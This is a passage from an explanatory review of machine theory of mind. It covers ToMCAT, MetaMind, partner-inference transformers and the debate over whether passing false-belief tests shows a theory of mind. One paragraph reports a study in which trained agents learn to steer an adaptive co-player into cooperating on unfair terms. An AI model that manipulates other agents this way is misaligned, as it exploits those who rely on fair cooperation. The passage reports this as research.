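ToMCAT's version of ToMnet learns from these recordings. It keeps the three modules but receives the observer's own observations. It also receives the observer's profile, because a partner behaves differently with different teammates. The model predicts the partner's next action, some statistics of the partner's later behaviour, and whether each of the partner's reward weights is positive, negative or zero.

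The signs of the weights label what the partner wants, and nobody could record them just by watching. Each of the seven profiles has a different pattern of signs, so the network can get every sign right by recognising which familiar profile the partner has. It does not have to work out what a partner with a new combination of weights wants.

### From a prediction to a plan

The second part of ToMCAT is a diffusion model, which uses the same technique as many image generators. It starts with random noise in place of both agents' next 64 observations and removes the noise in 15 steps, leaving a plausible future for the team. The observer's current observation and the 16 before it stay fixed, so the plan has to continue from them.

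To fit the plan to the partner, the model estimates the noise twice at each step, with and without some extra information y. This consists of the observer's profile and ToMnet's character and mental-state embeddings. The model then exaggerates the difference:

noise = noise without y + 1.2 × (noise with y − noise without y)

If the two estimates for a number are 0.50 and 0.70, the model uses 0.74. Another network computes which action would take the observer from each planned observation to the next.

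The observer makes a new plan only when its current one runs out or the kitchen differs too much from what that plan predicted. In the tests, it made about 65 plans per episode and earned the team 23.5 points, compared with 22.7 when it planned at every step and 13.8 when it planned only every 64 steps.

### With and without past episodes

Sequeira and colleagues paired ToMCAT with the agents they had trained by reinforcement learning. In one test, ToMCAT started with four past trajectories of a team with the same two profiles. In the other, it had none and had to compute the character embedding from what it saw during the first 100 steps of the episode. These are the team's average rewards over 500 episodes:

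| What the planner receives | Four past trajectories | None |
|---|---|---|
| No extra information | 10.9 | 10.6 |
| A target for the team's reward | 11.4 | 10.9 |
| Observer's own profile | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Own profile and both ToMnet embeddings | 23.5 | 12.5 |

With past trajectories, the embeddings clearly helped. They added 9.3 points, or about half a soup per episode, compared with the planner that received only the observer's profile. This is the fairest comparison because the full version received that profile too. Two agents that had trained together earned 42.0 points, so ToMCAT still scored far below a well-practised team.

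Without past trajectories, the full version lost its advantage. It earned 1.9 points more than the planner with no extra information, which was not a statistically significant difference, and slightly less than the planner with only its own profile. Sequeira and colleagues conclude that reasoning about teammates matters especially when there is no prior information about them, but their second test does not support this.

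The researchers suggest several reasons for the poor result. Both networks always received four past trajectories in training, so they had not learned to work without them. Early in an episode, the character embedding contains little useful information, and the observer may coordinate badly with its partner. The planner then generates a future that continues from this poor start. The recorded teams had also trained together, so the data lacked examples of poorly matched agents. The researchers propose training with varying amounts of past data, including none, and with randomly matched pairs.

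ToMnet did infer a good deal about its partner. With past trajectories, it assigned the partner's true profile a probability close to 1 from the first step. Without them, the average probability rose during the episode but never exceeded 0.89. This is a fairly confident identification, but it came too late or the planner could not use it.

Coordination in this kitchen is fragile in any case. Team reward fell from 42.0 to 10.4 when the researchers paired reinforcement-learning agents that had the right profiles but had trained with randomly chosen partners. The planner with a target for team reward was similarly sensitive to its partner, earning 34.6 points when both agents used it and 11.4 with a partner trained by reinforcement learning. Sequeira and colleagues suspect that this planner had learned to imitate the best team in the data, which works only if the partner does the same.

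### How partial the view was

Sequeira and colleagues describe ToMCAT's observations as partial but mention no limit on how far an agent can see. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the original Overcooked as fully observable. ToMCAT's observations leave out the partner's rewards, policy and identity, and its planner also received the partner's actions as input during training. The observations therefore seem to hide mainly the partner's motives, not the contents of the kitchen. This is a weaker restriction than LIAM's or ToMMY's, and no test required ToMCAT to recognise a false belief.

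The "unknown" partners in the second test were also familiar, but ToMCAT had no advance information about which one it was paired with. They had the same seven profiles as in training and used policies that had helped to produce the training data. Each partner had also already trained with an agent that had ToMCAT's assigned profile.

### Sequence models that infer a partner in context

MeLIBA, LIAM and ToMCAT each have a component that learns to predict the partner. Several newer systems rely more on a sequence model, such as a transformer, that adapts to the interaction history without changing its weights. In *StratFormer* (2026), a transformer adapts by attending to the opponent's past behaviour, with no separate inference module. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) prompts an off-the-shelf language model with earlier negotiations to simulate the opponent.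 *Sequence Modeling for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses one transformer to control several members of a team, pooling their histories to adapt to the other members. *PADiff* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is closer to ToMCAT because its diffusion model uses predictions about unfamiliar teammates during denoising.

Inferring a partner's strategy can also change how the partner behaves. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better in a single round by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The learning agents played half their games against each other and half against simple agents defined by five probabilities, which set the chance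 of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Nothing identified the opponent, so the learning agents had to infer its strategy from its moves.

Agents trained this way learned to cooperate. They ended up defecting when the researchers told them at the start whom they were facing, or trained them only against another learning agent. Weis and colleagues traced the difference to the agents' ability to adapt. They froze an agent that had learned to adapt to simple opponents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to steer the first into cooperating on unfair terms. When two agents that had learned to exploit others trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Other agents can therefore influence an observer that adapts to what it infers. This could not happen to ToMnet because the actors never reacted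 to it.

Adapting to new kinds of partner is much harder. Jing and colleagues tested two established methods in OvercookedV2, where agents have a limited view and the recipe changes after each successful delivery. One method trains a transformer on records of agents learning to play, so that it learns to continue their improvement. The other trains a transformer to choose the action an expert would take, given examples of the partner's behaviour. The training partners had been trained with reinforcement learning, while the test partners followed hand-written rules.

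Both methods often did worse than a random baseline, and neither improved noticeably as it gained experience with a partner. Longer histories and direct information about the partner's actions did not solve the problem. An agent that scores below random play has failed at more than predicting its partner's actions, so these results do not show how much of the difficulty comes from that prediction. The test is still stricter than ToMCAT's, whose partners all came from the training data.

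## MetaMind, an agent that uses its own beliefs as training labels

ToMCAT and LIAM learned about their partners partly from information that can't be seen by watching them, such as the partners' rewards or observations. An agent has this information about itself. MetaMind, published in 2026, uses its own goals and beliefs as training labels. It learns to infer them from its own actions, then applies the same inference to the actions of others.

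### Using one's own mind as a model

The idea comes from philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) contrasts two accounts of how people understand each other. In one, people rely on general knowledge of how minds work. In the other, called simulation theory, they use their own minds as models of other people's. A chess player can imagine being in her opponent's position, decide what she would do there and expect the opponent to do the same. She does not need to know how people make decisions, but the method works only if she and her opponent think alike. The prevailing view now is that people use both methods.

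Cuzzolin recommends that a machine with no evidence about another agent start by using its own thinking process to simulate that agent, then update its model of that agent with experience.

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues built an early version in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Their agent's policy is a network that takes in the state of the game, the agent's own goal and an estimate of the other player's goal. To improve this estimate, the agent runs the same network from the other player's position and adjusts the estimated goal until the network assigns a high probability to the move the other player made. In the corridor from the first section, a step left by the other player would move the estimate towards the blue block. This is much like inverse planning, with the agent's own policy in place of a hand-built planner.

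In one game, two players each have a secret colour. The team gains points for coins in either player's colour and loses points for coins in a third. The agents collected significantly more coins in their partner's colour than in the third colour. Other agents, which learned to predict their partner's next move instead of its goal, predicted the move correctly about half the time but collected coins in those two colours equally often.

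The advantage was smaller in a game where one player has to hold a door open for the other. An agent can use its own policy to interpret a partner only if it has learned to play the partner's role, and in this game it had to learn two roles.

Raileanu and colleagues also compared the inferred goals with the true ones. They counted an inference as correct only if it stayed right until the end of the game, which happened in about 60% to 80% of episodes. Both players saw the whole game, so the agent had no false beliefs to infer. The researchers left the case of players who differ from the agent to future work.

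### How MetaMind learns from itself

Wang, Shelim and colleagues (2026), in *MetaMind*, extended this approach to beliefs and to agents that see only part of their world. Each agent has a world model, a set of networks that predict the consequences of its actions so that it can plan ahead. An encoder turns the agent's current observation and its goal g into a vector b, which the researchers call its belief. MetaMind then works as follows:

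1. The agent acts alone and records its actions, its goal and its beliefs.
2. It trains one network to recover the goal from its past actions, and another to recover the belief from its current action and the recovered goal.
3. It checks whether its policy would produce the original action from the recovered belief and goal.
4. In a team, it feeds another agent's actions into the same two networks to infer that agent's goal and belief.
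5. It uses its own world model and policy to predict what the other agent will believe and do next, and takes this into account in its plan.

The second step has an inverse loss and the third a reflection loss. If ĝ and b̂ are the recovered goal and belief, a is the action and π is the agent's policy, the losses, summed over the steps of an episode, are

L(inverse) = Σ ‖ĝ − g‖² + ‖b̂ − b‖²

L(reflection) = Σ ‖π(b̂, ĝ) − a‖²

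The inverse loss measures how far the recovered goal and belief are from the true ones. The reflection loss measures the difference between the action the recovered goal and belief would lead to and the action the agent took.

To see the difference, suppose that each quantity in the corridor is a single number. The goal is 1 for the blue block and −1 for the red one. The belief is 1 if the agent thinks blue is on the left and red on the right, and −1 if it thinks the reverse. A step left is 1 and a step right is −1, so the right action is always the goal times the belief. The agent wants blue, believes that blue is on the left, and steps left. Here are three possible results of the inference:

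| Recovered goal | Recovered belief | Inverse loss | Reflection loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue (1) | Blue on the left (1) | 0 | 0 |
| Blue (1) | Blue on the right (−1) | 4 | 4 |
| Red (−1) | Blue on the right (−1) | 8 | 0 |

In the last row, both the goal and the belief are wrong, but together they still produce a step left. Wang and colleagues added the reflection loss to reduce this kind of ambiguity. This loss rules out combinations that would lead to a different action, but it cannot distinguish the first row from the last. The inverse loss can, because it uses the agent's own goal and belief as labels. The agent has no such labels when it watches another agent.

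### What the recovered belief leaves out

The vector b encodes only the agent's current observation and its goal, so it differs from a belief in the sense of the Sally-Anne test. If an actor saw the blue object and then walked out of sight of it, b would contain no record of the object. Unless the observation includes some history, b cannot represent Sally's outdated belief about the marble.

The network that recovers the belief also receives only an action and a goal estimated from earlier actions, and many situations can lead to the same action. With a squared loss, the best estimate is the average of the possible beliefs. If half of an agent's retreats were from one enemy and half from three, the best estimate of the number of enemies is two, even though the agent never retreated from two.

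MetaMind therefore infers the same belief for two agents that make the same moves, even if only one could see an important event. ToMnet's input included the swap and the actor's position, so it could predict that an actor close enough to see the swap would change course. MetaMind's inverse networks could not detect that the actor had noticed the swap until the actor's moves changed.

Before planning, MetaMind combines its teammates' predicted beliefs and goals into what Wang and colleagues call a collective belief. They train it to match the agent's own next belief. The training loss therefore doesn't penalize MetaMind for discarding a teammate's knowledge that doesn't affect what the agent will observe next.

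### When the right goal can be recovered

Wang and colleagues prove that an observer can recover another agent's goal from its actions if the two agents are similar enough. For each goal g in a list of candidates, the observer infers the other agent's belief from one action and predicts its next action. The differences between the actual and predicted actions form a vector Φ(g), and the observer picks the goal with the shortest vector.

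The theorem depends on two quantities. The margin γ is the smallest distance between the vector for the true goal g* and the vector for any other candidate:

γ = min ‖Φ(g) − Φ(g*)‖, over all candidates g other than g*

The mismatch δ measures how much the two agents differ in their policies, in their beliefs and in how they expect their beliefs to change. The observer recovers the right goal if

δ < γ / 2

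This is because the vector for the true goal has a length of at most δ. The vector for any other goal is at least γ away from the true goal's vector, so its length is at least γ − δ, which is more than δ if the condition holds.

Suppose the observer has only played in corridors with blue on the left and red on the right. It predicts a move of 1 (one square to the left) for an agent that wants blue and −1 for one that wants red. It watches five actions and makes four predictions. The predictions for the two goals differ by 2 each time, so the margin is √(4 × 2²) = 4, and the mismatch must be less than 2.

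In the first case, the other agent wants blue, has the same beliefs as the observer and differs only in moving 0.7 squares at a time. The mismatch is √(4 × 0.3²) = 0.6, so the theorem guarantees that the observer recovers the right goal. The vector for blue has length 0.6 and the one for red has length 3.4.

Suppose the other agent also wants blue but learned in corridors where the blocks were the other way round, so it walks right. The vector for blue has a length of 4, so the mismatch is at least 4 and the theorem does not apply. The vector for red has a length of 0, so the observer concludes that the agent wants red, because the observer assumes the agent shares its belief about where the blocks are.

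More varied experience doesn't solve the problem. If the observer has played in both kinds of corridor, it can explain a step left by either goal, given the matching belief. It predicts another step left under either explanation, so the margin is zero and the theorem doesn't apply, even if the other agent is an exact copy of the observer.

A second theorem gives the number of actions the observer needs to see for a given mismatch. But the mismatch also accumulates over time. If the agents differ by the same amount at every step, as in the reversed corridor example, the mismatch grows as fast as the margin, and watching for longer does not help.

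Both theorems concern goals, so they do not guarantee that the inferred beliefs are right. Wang and colleagues do not report the margin or the mismatch for the agents in their experiments, so it is unclear whether the condition held in those experiments.

### Results in StarCraft

They tested MetaMind on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which each agent controls one unit and sees only part of the map. They compared it with two other systems that use world models. MARIE pools information from all the agents during training, while DCWMC lets agents send each other messages. MetaMind does neither. These are the percentages of battles won on seven of the 13 maps, with the number of possible goals from the paper's appendix:

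| Map | Goals | MetaMind | MARIE | DCWMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 1 | 95.5 | 96.2 | 72.1 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 1 | 95.1 | 97.3 | 63.4 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 1 | 80.4 | 72.4 | 46.1 |
| corridor | 1 | 76.8 | 72.5 | 41.2 |
| 2s3z | 2 | 84.6 | 82.3 | 54.8 |
| MMM | 3 | 85.7 | 83.2 | 68.1 |
| 1c3s5z | 3 | 87.6 | 85.0 | 58.6 |

MetaMind did much better than DCWMC on every map. It also did better than MARIE on all but four easy maps, where MARIE was slightly ahead. This is a good result for a system that trains without pooled information.

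It is weaker evidence that MetaMind understands its teammates. MetaMind's largest lead over MARIE, eight percentage points, was on 3s_vs_5z, where three ranged units called stalkers face five zealots, which fight at close range. All three stalkers share one goal, so MetaMind doesn't have to work out which goal a teammate has. On the three maps with more than one goal, the lead was only two to three points. Those maps have as many goals as unit types, so identifying a teammate's goal may only require recognising its unit type.

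Wang and colleagues also do not report results for MetaMind without the inverse networks, so MetaMind's advantage could come from its world model or planner instead.

The battles may not require much inference about teammates. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, trained agents that received only their own identity and the time since the battle began. On 2s3z and 1c3s5z, these agents did as well as agents with normal observations. They failed completely on only four of the challenge's maps, including corridor but not 3s_vs_5z. The units start in the same places every time, so agents can often win by repeating a fixed sequence of moves.

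Ellis and colleagues point out that hidden information matters for teamwork only if one agent sees something that another needs and cannot work out alone. The units in these battles have such wide views that they mostly see the same things, so a stalker that assumes its teammates see what it sees will usually be right.

### Replacing a teammate

A second experiment tested MetaMind with unfamiliar partners. On each of eight maps, Wang and colleagues trained several teams, then replaced one member of a team with an agent from another training run. The average of the median win rates was 62.7% for MetaMind and 25.9% for MARIE. MetaMind also rarely failed badly, with a win rate of 59.4% at the 25th percentile, compared with 23.0% for MARIE.

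Few-shot tuning, which adjusts the belief network to a new partner using short sequences of the partner's actions, helped MetaMind somewhat. The network infers a belief from one action, and the world model predicts the belief that should follow. The tuning reduces the difference between this prediction and the belief that a slowly updated copy of the network infers from the partner's next action. This needs no labels, but it measures only consistency, so an inferred belief that never changed would also score well if the world model predicted no change.

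The new partners were similar to the old ones, since they had learned the same task on the same map with the same method. The results therefore show that MetaMind copes better than MARIE with partners that have slightly different habits, but not how it would do with partners that have different perception, goals or ways of planning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MetaMind assumes a shared task and may fail with opponents or with agents whose goals are not on its list. It also needs to observe its partners' actions.

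### Crediting others with one's own view

ToMnet's belief labels came from the actors it observed, so it could learn that some of them saw further than others. MetaMind's labels are just as accurate, but they describe MetaMind's own beliefs. They apply to other agents only on the assumption that those agents' goals and beliefs lead to actions in the same way as its own.

Suppose a stalker has learned to step back only when a zealot is close, but its new teammate steps back after every shot. When the teammate does this with no zealot in sight, the stalker infers that the teammate sees one nearby, because the stalker itself would step back only if it saw one. The inference passes the reflection check, since the stalker's own policy does step back from a nearby zealot. Few-shot tuning may also fail to correct the error, because the stalker's false inferences can be consistent with one another.

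A more familiar error is to assume that others know what you know, as when a child says that Sally will look in the box because the marble is there. In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models a card reading "81", with a toy monkey on the other side, and asked what the monkey saw. The expected answer was "18", the number turned upside down. Across 103 openly available models and 28 such cards, 76% of answers gave the number as it appeared from the camera and only 9% were correct, while guessing would have given 25%. In a control test, 24 of the models correctly answered 90% of the time that the monkey saw something different, so most of them could tell that the views differed but could not work out the monkey's view. The question is slightly odd, though, because the card stands upright with its back to the monkey, while the expected answer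 fits a card lying flat between the monkey and the camera.

MetaMind's inverse networks cannot make this error directly, because they do not take the agent's current observation as input. They attribute the agent's own habits, rather than its current view, to other agents.

Machines do not always make such errors. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models*, Yongsatianchot (2026) found that GPT-5 showed no sign of the bias in a task where people's own knowledge distorts their judgements of what others believe. Machines may also judge others' knowledge better than their own. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (2026), a group of language models that answered without extended reasoning acted correctly on what a teammate knew 89% of the time, but on their own knowledge only 53% of the time.

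People's mistakes suggest that simulation is not enough for them either. *Against simulation* (Saxe, 2005) describes an experiment in which four-year-olds and an adult watched someone take a hidden bead from a dish of red and green ones. Only the children knew that the bead was green. When asked what color the adult thought it was, most of the children said red. A child who projected her own knowledge would have said green, and one who simulated the adult correctly would have said that the adult did not know. Saxe concludes that the children applied the mistaken general rule that someone who doesn't know something must be wrong about it. An observer may need general rules like this, but more accurate, to understand agents that differ from itself.

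One compromise is for an agent to start with its own networks and adjust them to predict another agent. In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) gave an observer the networks of an agent that had learned to collect food in a small grid. The observer then watched another agent walk to a corner while a decoy moved at random. Its training penalised changes to the original networks but allowed them where they improved its predictions. After 35 episodes, the observer could imitate the other agent and perform nearly as well as it did. The observer saw the whole grid, and Kuhn and colleagues did not test how well the method works when the two agents are less alike.

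### The missing comparison

Neither the main text nor the appendix of *MetaMind* compares the inferred beliefs with what the other agents actually believed. Comparing the two agents' vectors directly would not be enough, because the same number can mean different things in separately trained networks. But the simulator has every agent's observations, so researchers could put a teammate's observation through MetaMind's own encoder and compare the result with the belief MetaMind inferred from the teammate's action. This would at least show whether MetaMind can infer what it would have believed in the teammate's place.

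Raileanu and colleagues made this kind of comparison for goals and showed that their agents began to favour coins in their partner's colour about when the inferred goals became reliable. Without a similar check, MetaMind's win rates do not show that its inferred beliefs are accurate, because a vector that recorded only a teammate's last action might have helped its planner just as much.

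## Whether passing these tests shows a theory of mind

The case for saying that a network such as ToMnet has a theory of mind rests on its test results. It has three premises:

1. The network correctly predicts what actors with false beliefs will do.
2. The best explanation is that it represents what those actors believe.
3. A system that represents what others believe has a theory of mind.

ToMnet's results support the claim about prediction fairly well, although it overestimated how much distant swaps would affect its actors. Critics mostly attack the other two claims. Some say a simpler explanation fits the same predictions, and others say representing beliefs is not enough for a theory of mind.

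### A rule that makes the same predictions

Psychologists first had this argument about chimpanzees. Povinelli and Vonk set out the sceptical side in *Chimpanzee minds* (2003), using an experiment with a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee. The two waited on opposite sides of a room while someone hid food in one of two cups, and the subordinate was let out first. It often went for the food if the dominant had been unable to watch, but less often if the dominant had watched. The subordinate may have understood what the dominant knew, or it may have followed a behavioural rule of leaving food alone if the dominant was facing the cup when the food went in.

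The subordinate needs the rule's information whether it follows the rule or infers what the dominant knows. To infer that the dominant knows where the food is, it must first notice that the dominant was there and facing the cups. That is already enough to predict that the dominant will go after the food, so inferring that the dominant knows where it is adds nothing to the prediction. In one control condition, a second dominant, which had not seen the food, replaced the one that had. The subordinate was bolder, but it could have noticed only that the newcomer had been absent. Povinelli and Vonk expected any further control to have the same problem.

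The objection carries over to ToMnet's swap test. Take an actor that wants the blue object and sees two squares in every direction. An observer could predict its moves in either of these ways:

- **By a rule.** The actor goes to the square where the blue object was when it was last within two squares of the actor.
- **By a belief.** The actor believes the blue object is where it last saw it, and goes there.

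Here is where each would send the actor:

| What happens | By the rule | By the belief |
|---|---|---|
| The object moves far from the actor | Old square | Old square |
| The object moves within two squares, in plain view | New square | New square |
| The object moves within two squares, behind a screen | New square | Old square |
| The object moves far away, and someone tells the actor | Old square | New square |

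ToMnet's mazes have no such screens, and nobody tells the actors anything, so both accounts always give the same predictions there. A defender of the rule can also add clauses about screens and messages, but the number of clauses grows quickly. If an actor can learn where an object is in three ways, and this affects four kinds of behaviour, separate rules need 12 links to connect each way of learning to each behaviour. An observer that first works out where the actor thinks the object is, and then uses that for every prediction, needs only seven.

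Povinelli and Vonk accept that some data could favour an explanation in terms of mental states on such grounds, but deny that the data on chimpanzees do. The data on ToMnet don't either, because the actors it observes learn about objects only by seeing them, and nearly all its predictions are about where those actors will go.

### Shortcuts

A high score is also doubtful evidence of a theory of mind because deep networks often find easier ways to get one than their designers intended. An image classifier, for example, may recognise an animal by the background. *Mind the gap* (Aru, Labash and colleagues, 2022) lists possible shortcuts of this kind in tests of theory of mind. An observer in a simulated false-belief test could rely on some combination of positions and distances, and an agent in a cooperative game could repeat its partner's last move.

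These systems include Labash's own agent, which learned to take food only when a dominant agent could not see it. It could have done this by using the food's position and the dominant agent's position and direction, without representing what the dominant agent saw. Aru and colleagues show that the tests cannot rule out such shortcuts, but not that any of these systems used one.

They trace the problem to training. A network can learn Go by training on Go, but no task strictly requires a theory of mind, so nobody can train a network on theory of mind directly. The Sally-Anne test samples an ability that children acquire elsewhere, not by taking the test repeatedly. ToMnet trained on thousands of episodes much like its test, so passing is weaker evidence of a theory of mind in ToMnet than in a child.

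In the control experiment, ToMnet trained without any swaps, so it could not have learned a rule about them. It could still have learned that distant objects have little effect on an actor's next move. Such a rule would also explain why the effect ToMnet predicted for a swap faded gradually instead of stopping at the edge of the actor's view, but so would an imprecise estimate of what the actor saw.

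Aru and colleagues point out that adults also fall back on shortcuts when they are busy with another task. A system that uses shortcuts may therefore still have a theory of mind, but passing a test that shortcuts can solve does not show that it does.

### Barriers that look alike

Povinelli and Vonk proposed a different kind of test, in which a chimpanzee first plays with two buckets, one red and one blue. She can see through the blue bucket when it is over her head, but not through the red one. She then meets two people, one wearing each bucket, and can beg for food from either. The colours are arbitrary, and she has never watched anyone else wear such a bucket, so she has no rule about how people in blue buckets behave. If she begs from the person in the blue bucket, she has presumably used her own experience to work out who can see her.

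In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues combined this idea with a false-belief test in 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. Each ape first spent about five minutes in front of a cloth barrier while an experimenter held objects behind it. The cloth was opaque for about half the apes and see-through from close up for the others, but the two barriers looked identical from a distance.

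All the apes later watched the same video. An actor sees an ape-like character hide an object in one of two boxes, then goes behind the barrier. The character moves the object to the other box and then takes it away. When the actor comes back, he reaches towards the middle, between the boxes, for six seconds, and an eye tracker records which box each ape looks at.

Apes that had learned the barrier was opaque looked longer at the box where the actor had last seen the object (p = 0.019). Apes that had seen through it had no significant preference (p = 0.42), and the difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.033). The evidence is fairly thin, because only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box during the reach and the groups did not differ in where they looked first. But both groups saw the same actions, so a rule based only on those actions cannot explain the difference in looking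 time.

Kano and colleagues concede that a longer rule could explain their result. The apes may have learned only whether the cloth blocks a line of sight, and then applied a rule they already had about how agents behave when their view is blocked. Henley and Povinelli raise the same objection to experiments of this kind, arguing that an ape needs to know whether the barrier comes between the actor and the banana but does not need the concept of seeing. Andrews, in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, argues that the bucket test fails by its inventors' own standard, and that researchers should stop asking subjects to predict behaviour. She would instead show them behaviour that makes no sense and see whether they look for an explanation. Povinelli himself later concluded that research in its current form cannot fix the flaw.

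At this point the two sides are hard to tell apart. An observer that tracks which things an actor has had a clear line of sight to, remembers where they were at the time, and expects the actor to act on that record has most of what a representation of belief should provide. The psychologist Ian Apperly and the philosopher Stephen Butterfill call something like this a minimal form of mind-reading. According to Kano and colleagues, it can record where an actor last encountered an object but not what the actor takes the object to be, so it should fail when the actor's choice depends on the latter. For example, if a box is blue on one side and pink on the other, an actor who has seen only the pink side will not look for a blue box there, even though he has seen that object.

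### The same tests in a gridworld

Some of these experiments are easier to run on machines, because researchers control everything a network has seen. Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2021), in *Social Cognition Paradigms ex Machinas*, reviewed 21 tasks from research on animals and children as candidates for a set of gridworld tests. For an unfamiliar material such as translucent glass, they suggest making one training set that includes it and one that does not. They do not expect any test to show that an agent "has ToM".

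ToMnet could not take the bucket test as it stands. Nothing ever blocks its view, so it cannot learn from its own experience how glass or a screen affects an actor's view. An agent with a limited view, such as Labash's, could take the test. It would first explore alone among red and blue walls, only one color of which it can see through, and then have to predict what an actor standing behind a wall of each color will do.

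Researchers could test whether ToMnet applies what it learns from one kind of behaviour to another. In training, actors would walk round blue glass to reach objects behind it, which shows that they can see through it, but objects would never be swapped behind the glass. In the test, they would be. ToMnet should predict at once that the actor will notice the swap if it uses a single estimate of what each actor has seen, but it would need new examples if it has learned a separate rule for each behaviour. The networks that failed on unfamiliar combinations of walls, goals and barriers in the infant-style tests give some reason to expect that ToMnet would need new examples.

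Aru and colleagues think the main contribution should come from examining the network's internals. Researchers can look for the units in an artificial network that represent another agent, change them and see which predictions change. If one group of units carried the actor's belief about the blue object, altering it should change the predicted next step, route and belief report together. Doering and colleagues did something close to this when they edited their observer's belief output, and its predicted destinations hardly changed.

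### Unprompted use

Gurney, Pynadath and Ustun (2024) argue in *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence* that even if a network represents what actors believe, it may fall short of what people do, because people think about other minds without being asked. Someone in a queue may guess that the customer in front is celebrating, or notice that a stranger is looking for something and offer to help. Nearly all tests instead prompt the subject, as when the experimenter asks where Sally will look.

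A prompt can hide an ability as well as create one. A child who answers "in the box" may understand Sally's mistake but fail to suppress the urge to say where the marble really is. The question can also help the child, because it indicates that Sally's point of view matters. Gurney and colleagues regard ToMnet's whole training as this kind of prompt. ToMnet always receives the entire grid and the same kind of question, so it never has to determine whether anyone's beliefs are relevant.

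This is a fair description of ToMnet, but it can support either side of the argument. In the swap tests, ToMnet's designers asked it only to predict what actors would do. If it took account of the actors' beliefs, it did so without being prompted to, much like an infant whose gaze researchers record. Gurney and colleagues themselves allow that some learned systems hint at spontaneous theory of mind, depending on how one views the systems' training.

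Spontaneous use is also hard to measure. Some of the infant studies have replicated poorly. In one task, adults respond faster when a figure on the screen faces the same dots that they can see. This looks like automatic perspective-taking, but an arrow in place of the figure has the same effect. Someone who thinks about beliefs only when asked can still attribute them, so spontaneous use seems a better requirement for what Gurney and colleagues call robust artificial social intelligence (social reasoning at the level of an adult) than for theory of mind itself.

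### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

A prediction may also be useless to the system that makes it. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict others literal theory of mind and the ability to respond well to them functional theory of mind. They measure functional theory of mind by regret, the difference between the reward r* from the best possible response and the reward r that the agent earned, added up over all rounds:

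regret = Σ (r* − r)

In their simplest test, a language model plays 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. A win earns 1 point and a loss costs 1. The best response wins every round, so a player that chooses at random has an average regret of 1 point per round. The researchers also asked each model to predict the opponent's moves, and worked out the regret it would have had if it had acted on those predictions:

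| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it acted on them | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple table of past results | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled to 32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama-2 almost always predicted its partner's next move correctly but played as if it could not. The distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason at length before answering, predicted poorly but played nearly perfectly. Its play was uneven, though, with a regret of 0.91 per round against a partner that followed a tit-for-tat rule.

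Telling a model its opponent's actual next move did not always help. Llama-3 70B still had a regret of 0.24 per round when given that move, three times that of the table.

These are old models, and predicting that an opponent that has played rock 49 times will play it again requires no insight into its mind. But the results show that a network can have information about another agent in one context and not use it in another. We assume that people who understand something about another person in one context will use it in others, which is why a few questions about Sally can tell us so much about a child.

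Functional theory of mind is not obviously closer to a real theory of mind. The table adapts well, but it contains only a record of past moves and rewards. Riemer and colleagues accept this, defining the ability by what it achieves and not requiring an explicit model of the other agent. ToMnet has no score under their definition because it never acts. ToMCAT does act, and its partner embeddings improved its play when it had past episodes to compute them from.

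### Eight principles for a machine

Cuzzolin tries to settle what should count before any testing starts. His formal definition has two parts. A learning process f turns an agent, or a class of agents, into a model m, and the model turns an environment into "insights", such as the agent's intention, next action or emotional state:

f: agents → models

m: environments → insights

ToMnet fits this quite well. The character embedding makes its prediction net into a model of one actor, which takes in a maze and returns predictions. But an observer that merely counted a random actor's moves would fit too. The eight principles that Cuzzolin draws from psychology, neuroscience and AI are much more demanding:

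| A machine theory of mind should | Does ToMnet? |
|---|---|
| Keep updating from experience | Partly. It updates its embeddings, but its weights stay fixed after training |
| Start from its own thinking when it has no evidence about an agent | No. It starts from what is typical of its training population |
| Learn from both observation and interaction | Partly. It only observes |
| Combine simulating others with testing hypotheses about them | No |
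| Seek out evidence to resolve ambiguities | No. It cannot choose what to watch |
| Handle beliefs about beliefs | No. Each actor is alone in its maze |
| Produce many kinds of output | Yes. It predicts actions, objects, routes and reported beliefs |
| Represent its own uncertainty | Largely. It gives probabilities, which sharpen as it sees more |

ToMnet thus does well on two of the eight and partly satisfies two more. Cuzzolin also considers training on true mental states artificial, because people rarely have access to them. This criticism counts against the experiment with belief labels.

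Some of these failures matter less than others to whether ToMnet attributes beliefs. Several principles describe how people acquire the ability, and an adult who stopped learning about other people would violate the first of these but still know where Sally will look. Sally's mistake also does not involve beliefs about beliefs. ToMnet's failure to search for evidence seems more serious. An observer that was puzzled by an actor's behaviour and went to check the box would be doing roughly what Andrews proposes to look for in apes.

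Cuzzolin adds that a theory of mind, unlike software that extrapolates a pedestrian's path, should explain behaviour as well as predict it. ToMnet does not explain behaviour, so its designers had to study its predictions to discover that it had separated left-hand from right-hand wall-followers.

### Judging a model by its use

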